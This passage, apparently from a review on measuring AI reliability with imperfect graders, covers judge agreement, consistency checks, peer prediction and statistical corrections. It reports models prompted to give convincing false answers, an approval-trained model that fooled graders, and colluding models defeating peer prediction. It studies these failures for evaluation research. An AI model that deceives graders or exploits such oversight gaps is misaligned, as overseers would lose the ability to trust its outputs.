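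Making a panel of judges more independent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Adding five weak models to six strong ones doubled the panel's effective size, to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, but the three strong models from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves.

Mistakes in the answer key can also look like shared errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 40 of 1,000 items, each a choice between two answers, and two judges each make genuine mistakes on 4% of the items, independently of each other. Both will usually give the true answer on the 40 items and be marked wrong. Each will appear to be about 92% accurate, and their measured errors will have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56 for three judges with 91–93% accuracy. They report that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed the correlation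 for the panel of small models, but those models make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect.

The same problem affects Kim and colleagues' figures. When an answer key is wrong, two models that both reject it count as agreeing on an error, and better models will do that more often. People who write exams also try to make some wrong options tempting, so a third is a low baseline. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Possible causes it lists include literal reading, shared training and disagreement among the human raters, but it couldn't determine which were responsible.

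The judges certainly share some real errors, as Qwen's lenient grading of a related model suggests, but nobody knows how much the best current models still do. Experts could find out by solving a sample of the items on which all the strong judges contradict the answer key, without seeing the key's answer or the judges'. Until then, it is safer to count agreement among three strong judges as one good opinion than as three.

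### Testing AI graders on mistakes that people found

First Proof's published referee reports provide an outside standard for AI graders. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built a benchmark from the June round. They left out one system whose proofs contained too many errors, and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. Of the 16 remaining proofs, three were correct and 13 contained a total of 24 separate errors. An AI grader has to quote the faulty passage and explain what is wrong with it.

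The team compared two ways of using GPT-5.5 to check proofs. In the usual method, the model reads the whole proof and lists the errors it finds. In the new method, it rewrites the proof as a series of small modules, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and then checks them one at a time.

| | Share of referees' errors found | Share of reported errors that matched a referee's |
|---|---|---|
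| Whole proof | 54% | 76% |
| Module by module | 66% | 77% |

The methods differed by about three errors out of 24, which could be luck. More importantly, a strong model missed a third or more of the errors the referees had reported. Repeating the module checks raised the share found to only 71%, so a proof that passed this grader could easily still be wrong.

Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' list as complete, so they count any other reported error as a false alarm. Some of these false alarms may be real mistakes, because a referee who has found a fatal gap has little reason to list every later slip. The human standard also depends partly on an AI system, since GPT-5.5 merged the referees' reports into the list of errors, searched for those errors, and decided whether its own descriptions matched. The benchmark has only three correct proofs, which is too few to measure how often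 a grader rejects a correct one.

The same team's larger benchmark avoids some of these problems. It contains 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the authors missed at first and later corrected. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, both methods still missed about 40% of these errors after eight attempts.

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI judges with human experts on 137 solutions to problems in number theory. The judges marked each written proof and any accompanying code as correct, partial or seriously flawed. On the code, they agreed with the experts 54.2% of the time, the same rate as marking everything "partial" would have achieved. When the judges received AI-written summaries and the results of running the code, this agreement rose to 63.3%.

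On the written proofs, the same help made the judges stricter. They wrongly marked about 8% of the faulty proofs as correct, down from 12%, but also accepted fewer of the correct proofs, 64% compared with 72%. Although agreement fell from 66.2% to 63.3%, an acceptance became better evidence that a proof was correct. It multiplied the odds of correctness by about eight with the help and six without it. The help was therefore worth having for an evaluator whose main worry is wrong proofs that pass.

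The experts' verdicts are a less independent standard than First Proof's. Sorani and colleagues gave their reviewers AI summaries that flagged possible problems, and the reviewers also used an AI assistant. Only one person reviewed each part of a submission. If an AI summary led a reviewer to overlook a gap, an AI judge that missed the same gap would have been counted as correct.

### When help adds information

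An evaluator can measure what an aid contributes by having graders work with and without it on outputs whose correctness is already known. The evaluator can then compare the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate in each condition. Agreement and confidence are not suitable measures, because good evidence and good salesmanship both raise them. Suppose half the outputs are correct and the evaluator tries two assistants.

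| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Approval rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 80% | 40% | 60% | 2.0 |
| Assistant A | 96% | 60% | 78% | 1.6 |
| Assistant B | 88% | 22% | 55% | 4.0 |

Assistant A makes graders more willing to accept every output, so their acceptance is weaker evidence that an output is correct. Assistant B helps graders tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, though they might well enjoy working with A more.

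An assistant or critic is most likely to resemble B when it directs graders to something they can check, such as a sentence in the source or an input that crashes the program. Debate is most likely to work when both sides are equally able and the judge can verify the facts they cite. An AI judge needs either a correct reference answer or a record of answering similar questions correctly. Adding a second judge helps much only if its mistakes differ from the first's. If none of these conditions holds, the assistant, debate or judge mostly adds another plausible opinion.

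Evaluators should also test the worst case by instructing the assistant to defend the wrong answer on some of the items with known answers and counting how many graders it convinces. A low number would be reassuring about that assistant and those graders, but evaluators would have to repeat the test after any training that rewarded the assistant for changing graders' minds.

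## What can be learned when there is no answer key?

Almost every test of graders described so far used some outputs already known to be correct or incorrect. An evaluator may have no such outputs, such as when a system makes forecasts for the 2040s, or when the only people able to check its work are the graders whose competence is in doubt. The evaluator can then measure only how often the graders agree and how consistent the system's answers are with each other. Disagreements and inconsistencies can prove that some verdicts or answers are wrong, but estimating accuracy requires assumptions that the verdicts can't confirm.

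### Disagreement proves that someone is wrong

Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers right or wrong and differ on 30 of them. One grader must be wrong on each of those 30, so together they have made at least 30 mistakes. At least one grader has therefore made 15 or more and is at most 85% accurate. This holds regardless of the subject or the graders' training, even if their errors are related.

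The 30 disagreements don't show which grader is worse. One could be perfect and the other 70% accurate. Both could also be far less than 85% accurate, because the 70 answers they agree on include any that both misjudged. If they had agreed on all 100, the evaluator would have learned nothing about how accurate they are.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, uses this asymmetry to build an alarm for AI judges. The evaluator sets a requirement, such as that every judge must be right on more than half of the items of each kind. A program then checks, for every possible make-up of the answer key, whether all the judges could meet the requirement given their verdicts. If no make-up would allow this, at least one judge has failed the requirement, and the alarm goes off.

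Even one judge's totals narrow the possibilities. Suppose a judge labels four of ten items "a" and six "b". Without those totals, there are 286 possible combinations of how many items are really "a", how many of those the judge labeled correctly, and how many "b" items it labeled correctly. Only 35 fit the totals. For example, suppose the answer key has seven "a" items and only one of the judge's six "b" verdicts is right. The other five items it labeled "b" are really "a", which leaves only two "a" items that it labeled correctly. A claim that it got three "a" items right must therefore be false.

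In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrates the alarm on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, in which a judge decides whether model a's answer is better, model b's is better, or they tie. The two judges were GPT-4 and the majority view of the benchmark's creators. He claims that no answer key could put both judges above 50% on all three labels, but the following one does.

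| First judge | Second judge | Comparisons | Suppose the right answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 3 | a |
| a | b | 2 | a |
| tie | a | 1 | a |
| tie | b | 6 | a for one, b for three, tie for two |
| b | b | 10 | b |
| tie | tie | 3 | tie |

This key has 7 "a", 13 "b" and 5 ties. The first judge is right on 71% of the "a" items, 77% of the "b" items and all the ties, and the second is right on 57%, 100% and 60%, respectively. An alarm set at 50% should therefore not have gone off. With a key of 6 "a", 15 "b" and 4 ties, both judges can even be right on at least two-thirds of the items for every label. Corrada-Emmanuel repeats the example in his other 2025 paper with a threshold of about 46%, and the same keys are counterexamples there too.

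Both judges had done badly on at least one label when measured against the votes of human experts. The first got 25% of the "a" items right, and the second got 14% of the ties right. So the alarm's conclusion was true, but it didn't follow from the disagreement. That is a serious problem for an alarm whose main advantage is that it never goes off without proof. The mistake is in the worked example, and the principle behind it is sound.

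The principle has a limit that a better program couldn't remove. The alarm can't detect anything if all the graders fail in the same way, as Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) acknowledge in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*. They suggest using enough graders that a few failing is more likely than all failing at once. That is reasonable for graders with unrelated weaknesses, but strong AI judges make many of the same errors.

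An evaluator can also use the alarm to check an answer key, by entering the key as one more grader. If the graders can all meet the requirement without the key but not with it, either the key or one of the graders is at fault, and someone should review the disputed items.

### Contradictions within one system

An evaluator with a single system and no graders can look for contradictions among the system's answers. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team must survive the group stage to win, so at least one of these numbers is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament.

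Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general procedure. The evaluator picks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even though nobody knows the answers themselves, and checks whether the system's answers are related in that way.

Researchers checked the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Nobody can say exactly what a difficult position is worth, but a beginner can see that rotating the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Across 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. Another check used 400,000 positions with only one legal move, where playing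 the move can't alter the outcome. The rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of them. In one game between masters, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but put the chance at 0% after that move.

A search designed to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

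The checks also found errors in language models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get worse in later years, which is impossible because a record changes only when someone beats it. When asked to make bail decisions, GPT-3.5 was sometimes more willing to grant bail if the suspect had committed more crimes.

These failure rates measure how often a system's outputs are inconsistent, not how often they are wrong. If Leela overrates a position by the same amount however the board is turned, it passes the check. When two ratings do contradict each other, a person still doesn't know which of the two to distrust. Consistency checks also require somebody to get the rule right. Under the rules of chess, the rotation clearly shouldn't change the rating, but in the bail example a lawyer might want to know what else differed between the two suspects.

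### Does a consistent forecaster forecast better?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked whether contradictions between a forecaster's predictions could be used to estimate its accuracy years before the outcomes are known. One of their ten checks is that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%. Another is that the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, must equal the probability of both.

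To score violations, they imagined someone betting against the forecaster. If it gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance, a gambler can sell it a $1 ticket on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The bigger the guaranteed profit, the worse the contradiction. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, the team's version of this profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

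Probabilities of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and score 0.010, which is about the team's threshold for a failure. Probabilities of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points off, but they score 0.057. The second case counts as more serious because errors near certainty cost a bettor more.

The team tested eight language models, with and without written-out reasoning, on questions that had already resolved. More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores. For some checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, but for others it was weak.

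A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, which shows why some of them are so uninformative. Its probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 100%, and it gives the same answer however a question is worded. It fails only the three checks that require combining probabilities, such as the conditional one, where it answers 50% when the answer should be 50% of 50%, or 25%. A forecaster could also pass all ten without knowing anything about the future. It could make up a detailed history of the next decade with no contradictions and call every event in it certain, and its forecasts would be perfectly consistent but mostly wrong.

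Among the models tested, the more consistent ones were also more accurate, presumably because more capable models are better at both. Paleka and colleagues tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program generated related questions and adjusted the forecasts to make them consistent with one another. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks that the program optimised, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate. Consistency can therefore help an evaluator compare systems that nobody has tuned for it, but, like approval, it will stop helping once developers start to train on it.

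A language model also wrote the related questions in this study, and another model call checked that each supposed negation was one. If a question and its "negation" don't cover every possible outcome, perhaps because their deadlines differ, a good forecaster will look inconsistent. The team has released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers will eventually be able to test whether the correlation holds for longer forecasts.

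### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A more ambitious statistical method, *latent class estimation*, uses the pattern of agreement among graders to estimate each grader's accuracy. The latent class is the hidden fact behind the verdicts, such as whether an output is correct. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) traces machine-learning researchers' interest in the method to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene on doctors who reviewed patients' files.

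1. Guess the correct answer to each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each grader's error rates as if those guesses were the answer key.
3. Work out the probable answers again, giving more weight to the graders who now look more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The logic is easiest to see with two graders who are equally accurate, make their mistakes independently, and do equally well on correct and wrong outputs. Half of the outputs are correct. If p is their accuracy, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

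agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

If they agree 82% of the time, p must be 90% or 10%, since two graders who are wrong nine times out of ten agree as often as two who are right nine times out of ten. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues make the general point that even the exact solution for independent errors leaves two possible sets of accuracies, and the evaluator has to choose between them. Evaluators usually assume that the graders are better than chance, which is safe for most tasks but not when convincing mistakes are common. That assumption would have been wrong for some of the graders in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment.

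Three graders can have different accuracies. If a grader's accuracy is p, its edge over chance is q = 2p − 1. For any two graders, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their edges. If A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A's edge squared is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so its edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives accuracies of 80% for B and 70% for C.

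This shortcut fails if graders are better at recognising correct outputs than wrong ones, as lenient graders are. Suppose half of the outputs are correct, and two graders independently accept every correct output and 60% of the wrong ones. They agree on all the correct outputs and 52% of the wrong ones, or 76% overall. From this, the formula gives an accuracy of 86%, but each grader is only 70% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel found this kind of mistake in a published method, which treated errors as independent across the whole test when they were independent only within each type of item.

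The full method avoids the mistake by giving each grader a separate true positive rate and false positive rate, but this requires more data. Two graders and one set of outputs yield only three independent numbers, because the shares of the four combinations of verdicts must add up to 100%. There are five unknowns, which are the two rates for each grader and the share of correct outputs. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that a second group of items can solve this problem. If the share of correct outputs differs between the groups while the graders' rates stay the same, the second group adds three numbers and only one unknown, which makes six of each.

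If the two groups are outputs from two different AI systems, the graders' rates will probably differ between them, because one system's mistakes may be more convincing than the other's. Using two batches of outputs from one system, one on easier topics and one on harder topics, would be a little safer, though mistakes on harder topics may also be harder to spot.

### When everyone makes the same mistakes

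All these calculations assume that, once we know whether an output is correct, knowing one grader's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. This table shows what happens when graders share some of their mistakes. Each grader is 80% accurate, and the last column gives the result of the simple formula for two graders.

| Share of mistakes in common | How often they agree | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
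| None | 68% | 80% |
| Half | 82% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Graders who make all the same mistakes always agree, so they look perfect. The middle row is more dangerous in practice. Its graders agree about as often as independent graders who are 90% accurate, so nobody could tell the two panels apart from the 82% agreement rate alone.

Corrada-Emmanuel adds shared errors to the model with a term for how much more often two graders are both right about a type of item than they would be if their errors were independent. But three graders produce only seven independent numbers, and the model already has seven unknowns without shared errors. Allowing for every kind of shared error among the three graders adds eight more unknowns.

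Adding a fourth grader helps somewhat, because the evaluator then has 15 numbers to estimate nine unknowns and can test whether the assumption of independence fits the data. The test may reveal that two graders learned from the same textbook if the other two didn't. If all four did, their shared mistakes look just like correct answers, and the model fits perfectly.

The method estimates accuracy by finding a hidden category that explains why graders agree, but it can't determine whether that category is correctness. If graders accept outputs because they look right, and each independently misjudges an output's appearance one time in ten, any two of them will agree 82% of the time. The method will then correctly report 90% accuracy, but this is their accuracy at recognising plausible outputs.

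### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

*Peer prediction* comes from the study of incentives, where economists wanted honest reports from people whose answers they couldn't check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, called the expert although it may be very weak, predicts what one participant (the target) answered, first without help and then after reading the answer of another (the source). The source's score is

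log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the expert gives the answer the target actually gave a probability of 20% before reading the source's answer and 50% after, the source earns log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. If reading the source's answer lowers the probability to 10%, the source earns −0.69. Every participant takes a turn as source with every other participant as target, and no part of the calculation uses the correct answer.

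The method rests on a theorem about incentives. Suppose the participants and experts share a *prior*, meaning that they agree on how likely every combination of participants' answers is. If all the others answer honestly, no participant can expect to raise its score by altering its answer, because doing so can only discard information that would have helped to predict the others' answers. No other stable pattern of behaviour gives anyone a higher expected score.

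Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic because people have different experiences and developers train models on different data. They prove an approximate version for large, varied pools of participants and experts drawn from the same population. The theorems don't cover participants that collude.

In the experiments, the team prompted some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers, using a collection of 37,079 questions in 85 fields, from mathematics to law. The team measured how well each method's scores separated the honest copies from the deceptive ones. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size, while peer prediction still worked when the sizes differed by a factor of more than 100. The trend also appeared in the approval-trained reading model from Wen and colleagues'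 experiment, which nobody had told to deceive.

A weaker expert does better, which seems strange, but the team has a sensible explanation. An expert that can work out the answer alone has little use for the source. A weak one has to rely on it, so its predictions get much better or much worse depending on whether the source is honest.

The scores were also useful in training. The team fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters.

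### Truth or mutual predictability?

In the theorem, an "honest" model reports what it believes, which can be false. A simple case shows how much error this allows. Two models answer yes-or-no questions, half of the answers are "yes", and the expert knows how often the two models agree.

| The two models | Accuracy | Agreement | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with independent mistakes | 90% | 82% | 0.22 |
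| Both report the opposite of what they believe | 10% | 82% | 0.22 |
| Honest, with identical mistakes | 80% | 100% | 0.69 |

The method punishes deception in the sense that a model lying alone, to an expert expecting honesty, would average −0.75. If both models lie and the expert has learned to expect it, they score the same as if they had been honest. The theorem allows this because it establishes only that no other stable arrangement scores higher than honesty. In the last row, the less accurate pair scores three times as high as the more accurate pair because its two models make the same mistakes.

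Some of the experiments show the same weakness. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured the deceptive copies once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, the results became mixed only when three of the four were deceptive. In another experiment, with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, weak experts still had an advantage. So peer prediction isn't just a majority vote. Someone who understands a tricky question can often guess how others will get it wrong, so an honest answer can help predict even a deceptive one.

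The score's link with correctness was much weaker than its link with honesty. For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 at best, with an expert of half a billion parameters, and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. An AI judge of 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. That explains only part of the result, because a score with a bell-shaped distribution that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still reach a correlation of about 0.8, and using a right-or-wrong label cannot turn a positive correlation negative.

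When the team averaged scores over whole subjects, the correlation rose to 0.50. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. We would expect this pattern if peer prediction rewards whatever makes answers predictable. In mathematics, the truth makes them predictable, because you can infer a lot about other people's answers from a correct derivation. In general knowledge, a popular misconception may often make them predictable instead, though the study didn't test that explanation.

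The choice of expert also matters a great deal. When the team ran an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model against each other, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models they paired. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. This is good advice, but it means the method works best for people who already have some of the answers.

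### Testing whether a grader knows the rules

de Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, offers what sounds like a stronger guarantee. The *No-Data Algorithm* borrows from cryptography, where one party can convince another that it knows a secret without revealing it. Here the secret is how to label items correctly. The grader and a second program, the verifier, share a rubric made up of yes-or-no criteria. An *aggregation rule*, such as "correct if every criterion is met", turns the results into a label, and the grader claims to know it. For each item they play several rounds.

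1. The grader produces a new item that it claims is similar to the original, together with a label. It can't change either afterwards.
2. The verifier picks one of two challenges at random.
3. In one challenge, the verifier goes through the criteria, splitting any compound ones into their parts, and checks that for each piece of the original there is a piece of the new item that gives the same results.
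4. In the other, it checks that the two items as a whole get the same list of results from the rubric.
5. If the grader fails, the game ends and counts as a failure. Otherwise they play another round.

The grader's success rate is the share of items on which it survives every round. De Wynter claims that a grader that doesn't know the labels has a (1/4)^r chance of surviving r rounds, which is 1.6% for the three rounds used in the experiments.

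The proof doesn't seem to support that figure. It covers a cheat who can prepare for either challenge but not both. Half the time, the verifier picks the challenge the cheat has prepared for, so the cheat should survive a round with probability at least 1/2. Three rounds would then let through at least 12.5% of cheats. This would be easy to fix, because seven rounds would bring that share below 1%.

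A more serious problem is that neither challenge involves the label. Both compare the new item with the original under the rubric, so a grader who can apply the criteria might pass without knowing how to combine them. In one of the paper's own experiments, a small program called a decision tree labelled strings of ones and zeros, where the correct label was a majority vote of three criteria. It passed the challenges on 100% of the items, but only 62% of its labels were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

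The results were better in a more realistic test. GPT-4.1 judged chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with about half a million speakers, and four native speakers labelled the same answers. With a rubric it knew how to apply, GPT-4.1 had a success rate of 86–88%, and about 76% of its labels matched the speakers' labels. With another rubric, whose requirements included answering in Dutch, its success rate fell to about 1% and its labels were no better than chance. The success rate can therefore reveal that a grader is applying the wrong rules. But GPT-4.1 also acted as the verifier, so it could make the same mistakes in both roles, and de Wynter chose the prompts that worked best on labelled examples.

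All of this assumes that the rubric and the aggregation rule together define the correct label. De Wynter defends this assumption by arguing that an item must have some reason for its label, and acknowledges that the algorithm therefore "measures what it is told to measure". If the real rules are unknown, users can write their own, but the guarantee then applies only to the rules they wrote.

Suppose a law firm's rubric for legal advice requires a cited statute, a definite conclusion and no contradictions. An AI judge could apply these criteria flawlessly through a hundred rounds and still approve advice based on a statute that Parliament repealed last year. The firm would have good evidence that the judge follows the rubric, but no evidence that the advice it approves is legally correct. The firm could add a criterion that the advice must be correct, as the West Frisian rubric did for its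 answers, but the judge and the verifier would then have to decide what is correct without help from the algorithm.

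## How is a reliability figure calculated from imperfect graders?

An evaluator who knows how often graders accept correct and wrong outputs can work backwards from the approval rate to the system's reliability. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and gave the correction. It is a rearrangement of the approval equation, with r as the system's reliability:

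approval = r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR

approval − FPR = r × (TPR − FPR)

r = (approval − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose graders approve 80% of a system's outputs and accept 95% of the correct ones. For realistic false positive rates, we can use the two from Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, which were 41.0% before a model was trained for approval and 65.1% after. The system's reliability is then (0.80 − 0.41) / (0.95 − 0.41), or about 72%, at the lower rate and (0.80 − 0.651) / (0.95 − 0.651), or about 50%, at the higher one. These are not results for Wen and colleagues' models, because the 80% and 95% are invented.

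### When the two rates are close

The correction divides by the gap between the two rates, so a small gap magnifies every error in the numerator. The table gives the corrected reliability for an approval rate of 80%.

| False positive rate | If TPR is 90% | If TPR is 95% | If TPR is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.0% | 80% | 72% | 66% |
| 65.1% | 60% | 50% | 43% |
| 75.0% | 33% | 25% | 20% |

In the middle column, a one-point mistake in the approval rate changes the answer by 1.9 points in the top row, 3.3 in the next and 5 in the last. If the rates are equal, the formula divides by zero.

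*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives the example of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors gives an estimated prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true prevalence could easily be zero or three times the estimate. If the one uninfected person who was wrongly flagged had tested negative, the estimate would have been 5.7%.

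The correction can also give impossible answers. The corrected reliability is negative if the approval rate is below the grader's false positive rate, and exceeds 100% if the approval rate is above the true positive rate. Either the samples were too small or the error rates were measured on outputs unlike the ones under test. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples for one of its AI judge's error rates on a film dataset, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the correction to accuracy scores for AI judges, and 30 of the 35 corrected scores exceeded 100%. For 28 of those, the entire 95% interval was above 100%, so small samples alone don't explain the result.

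The correction also cannot recover defects that a grader never detects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that reported no defects in a batch of an AI agent's work where human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected defect count was zero or less.

### Error rates have to be measured on the system under test

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a grader's error rates can be measured once and reused for every new system if the grader's verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. They consider this assumption reasonable for an AI judge that always runs with the same instructions. But Wen and colleagues' graders also had the same instructions throughout, and their false positive rate still rose by 24 points when the model changed.

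Suppose a system is right half the time before and after approval training, and the training's only effect is to raise the graders' false positive rate from 41.0% to 65.1%. Approval rises from 68% to 80%. An evaluator who corrects for grader error using the old error rates will report that reliability rose from 50% to 72%. The correction increases the false gain from 12 points to 22 and makes it look more rigorous.

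AI judges can also grade one model's answers less accurately than another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges grade two models' answers to exam questions with known answers. Measured against those known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology. One judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a gap between its true and false positive rates of only 9 points for Gemma, compared with 38 for Qwen.

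| Method, using Mistral Large's verdicts | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Sharing the error rates made the comparison worse than no correction. Measuring them separately removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

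Fiedler recommends checking whether the gap between the two rates is the same for both systems. In mathematics, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6) even though the models were practically equal. Passing this check is therefore not enough to justify shared rates when two systems perform similarly.

### The interval

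Three samples contribute uncertainty to a corrected score: the outputs that graders marked, the verified correct outputs that gave the true positive rate, and the verified wrong outputs that gave the false positive rate. Let a be the approval rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, and let n, m₁ and m₀ be the sizes of the three samples. Then

variance = [a(1 − a)/n + r²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − r)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (t − f)²,

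and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

For the more persuasive system, with 1,000 graded outputs and error rates estimated from 100 verified correct outputs and 100 verified wrong ones, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00016, 0.00012 and 0.00057. Dividing their sum by 0.299² gives a variance of 0.0095. The margin is therefore 19 points, so the system's reliability could be anywhere from 31% to 69%. The table shows what would change that margin.

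| What the evaluator has | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 verdicts, uncorrected | 80% | ±2.5 points |
| The same, corrected with exactly known error rates | 50% | ±8 |
| Corrected with rates from 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs | 50% | ±19 |
| The same rates, but a million verdicts | 50% | ±17 |
| 1,000 verdicts, rates from 400 correct and 400 wrong outputs | 50% | ±12 |
| No verdicts, just 200 random outputs verified | 50% | ±7 |

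The uncorrected score has the smallest margin of error and is the only one whose interval does not contain the true value. Collecting more verdicts hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate.

The last row is a reason for caution about using this correction. At 50% reliability, an evaluator would have to verify about 200 random outputs to find 100 correct and 100 wrong ones. Counting the correct outputs among those 200 would give a much better estimate of reliability than using the 200 to correct the graders.

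Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a better estimate than a direct count. A judge that is equally good at recognising correct and wrong outputs must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where the system is 50% reliable. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition for that task, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

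The method produces reliable intervals when its assumptions hold. In simulations of a judge with a 90% true positive rate and a 30% false positive rate, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did. The paper also suggests using a small pilot sample to decide how many correct and wrong outputs to verify, but its shortcut for choosing these numbers assumes an accurate judge. In the example above, the shortcut would recommend verifying slightly more correct outputs than wrong ones, when the best split is about two wrong outputs for every correct one.

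The formula treats outputs as independent. If they come in groups, an evaluator can resample whole groups thousands of times and measure how much the estimate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar comments. Its AI classifier had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs of comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Each of 10,000 repetitions resampled the 82 papers and redrew both of the classifier's error rates, so the interval reflects uncertainty from the sample of papers and from each error rate. The method still assumes that the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

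An evaluator who can't verify a random sample of real outputs can still use the Rogan–Gladen correction by testing graders on items with known answers. The share of wrong items in the test can differ from the share in real use, but the estimate will be too high if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones. For example, if graders accept 41.0% of the planted mistakes and 65.1% of the real ones, the evaluator will report 72% reliability for a system that is right half the time.

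### Correcting many cheap verdicts with a few verified ones

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses the verified sample more directly. It applies to any easily obtained predictions, which here are the graders' verdicts.

1. Graders or an AI judge mark a large number of outputs.
2. The evaluator draws a smaller random sample from the same source, has it graded in the same way, and finds out which of its outputs are really correct.
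3. In that sample, the evaluator calculates how far the approval rate exceeds the share of correct outputs.
4. The evaluator subtracts the excess from the approval rate on the large set.

So

estimate = approval on the large set − (approval in the sample − share correct in the sample).

Suppose graders approve 80% of 10,000 outputs from the persuasive system. The evaluator verifies another 200 and finds that 104 are correct and 96 are wrong. The graders approved 99 of the correct outputs and 63 of the wrong ones, for a total of 162, or 81%. Only 52% were correct, so the graders overstated reliability by 29 points on this sample. Subtracting 29 points from the original 80% gives an estimated reliability of 51%.

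This correction works however bad the graders are. If the system becomes more persuasive, graders will also accept more wrong outputs in the sample, so the evaluator will subtract more. But the sample has to be random. A deliberately chosen set of 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs would suit the Rogan–Gladen correction but could make the result of this one badly wrong.

The 95% margin is

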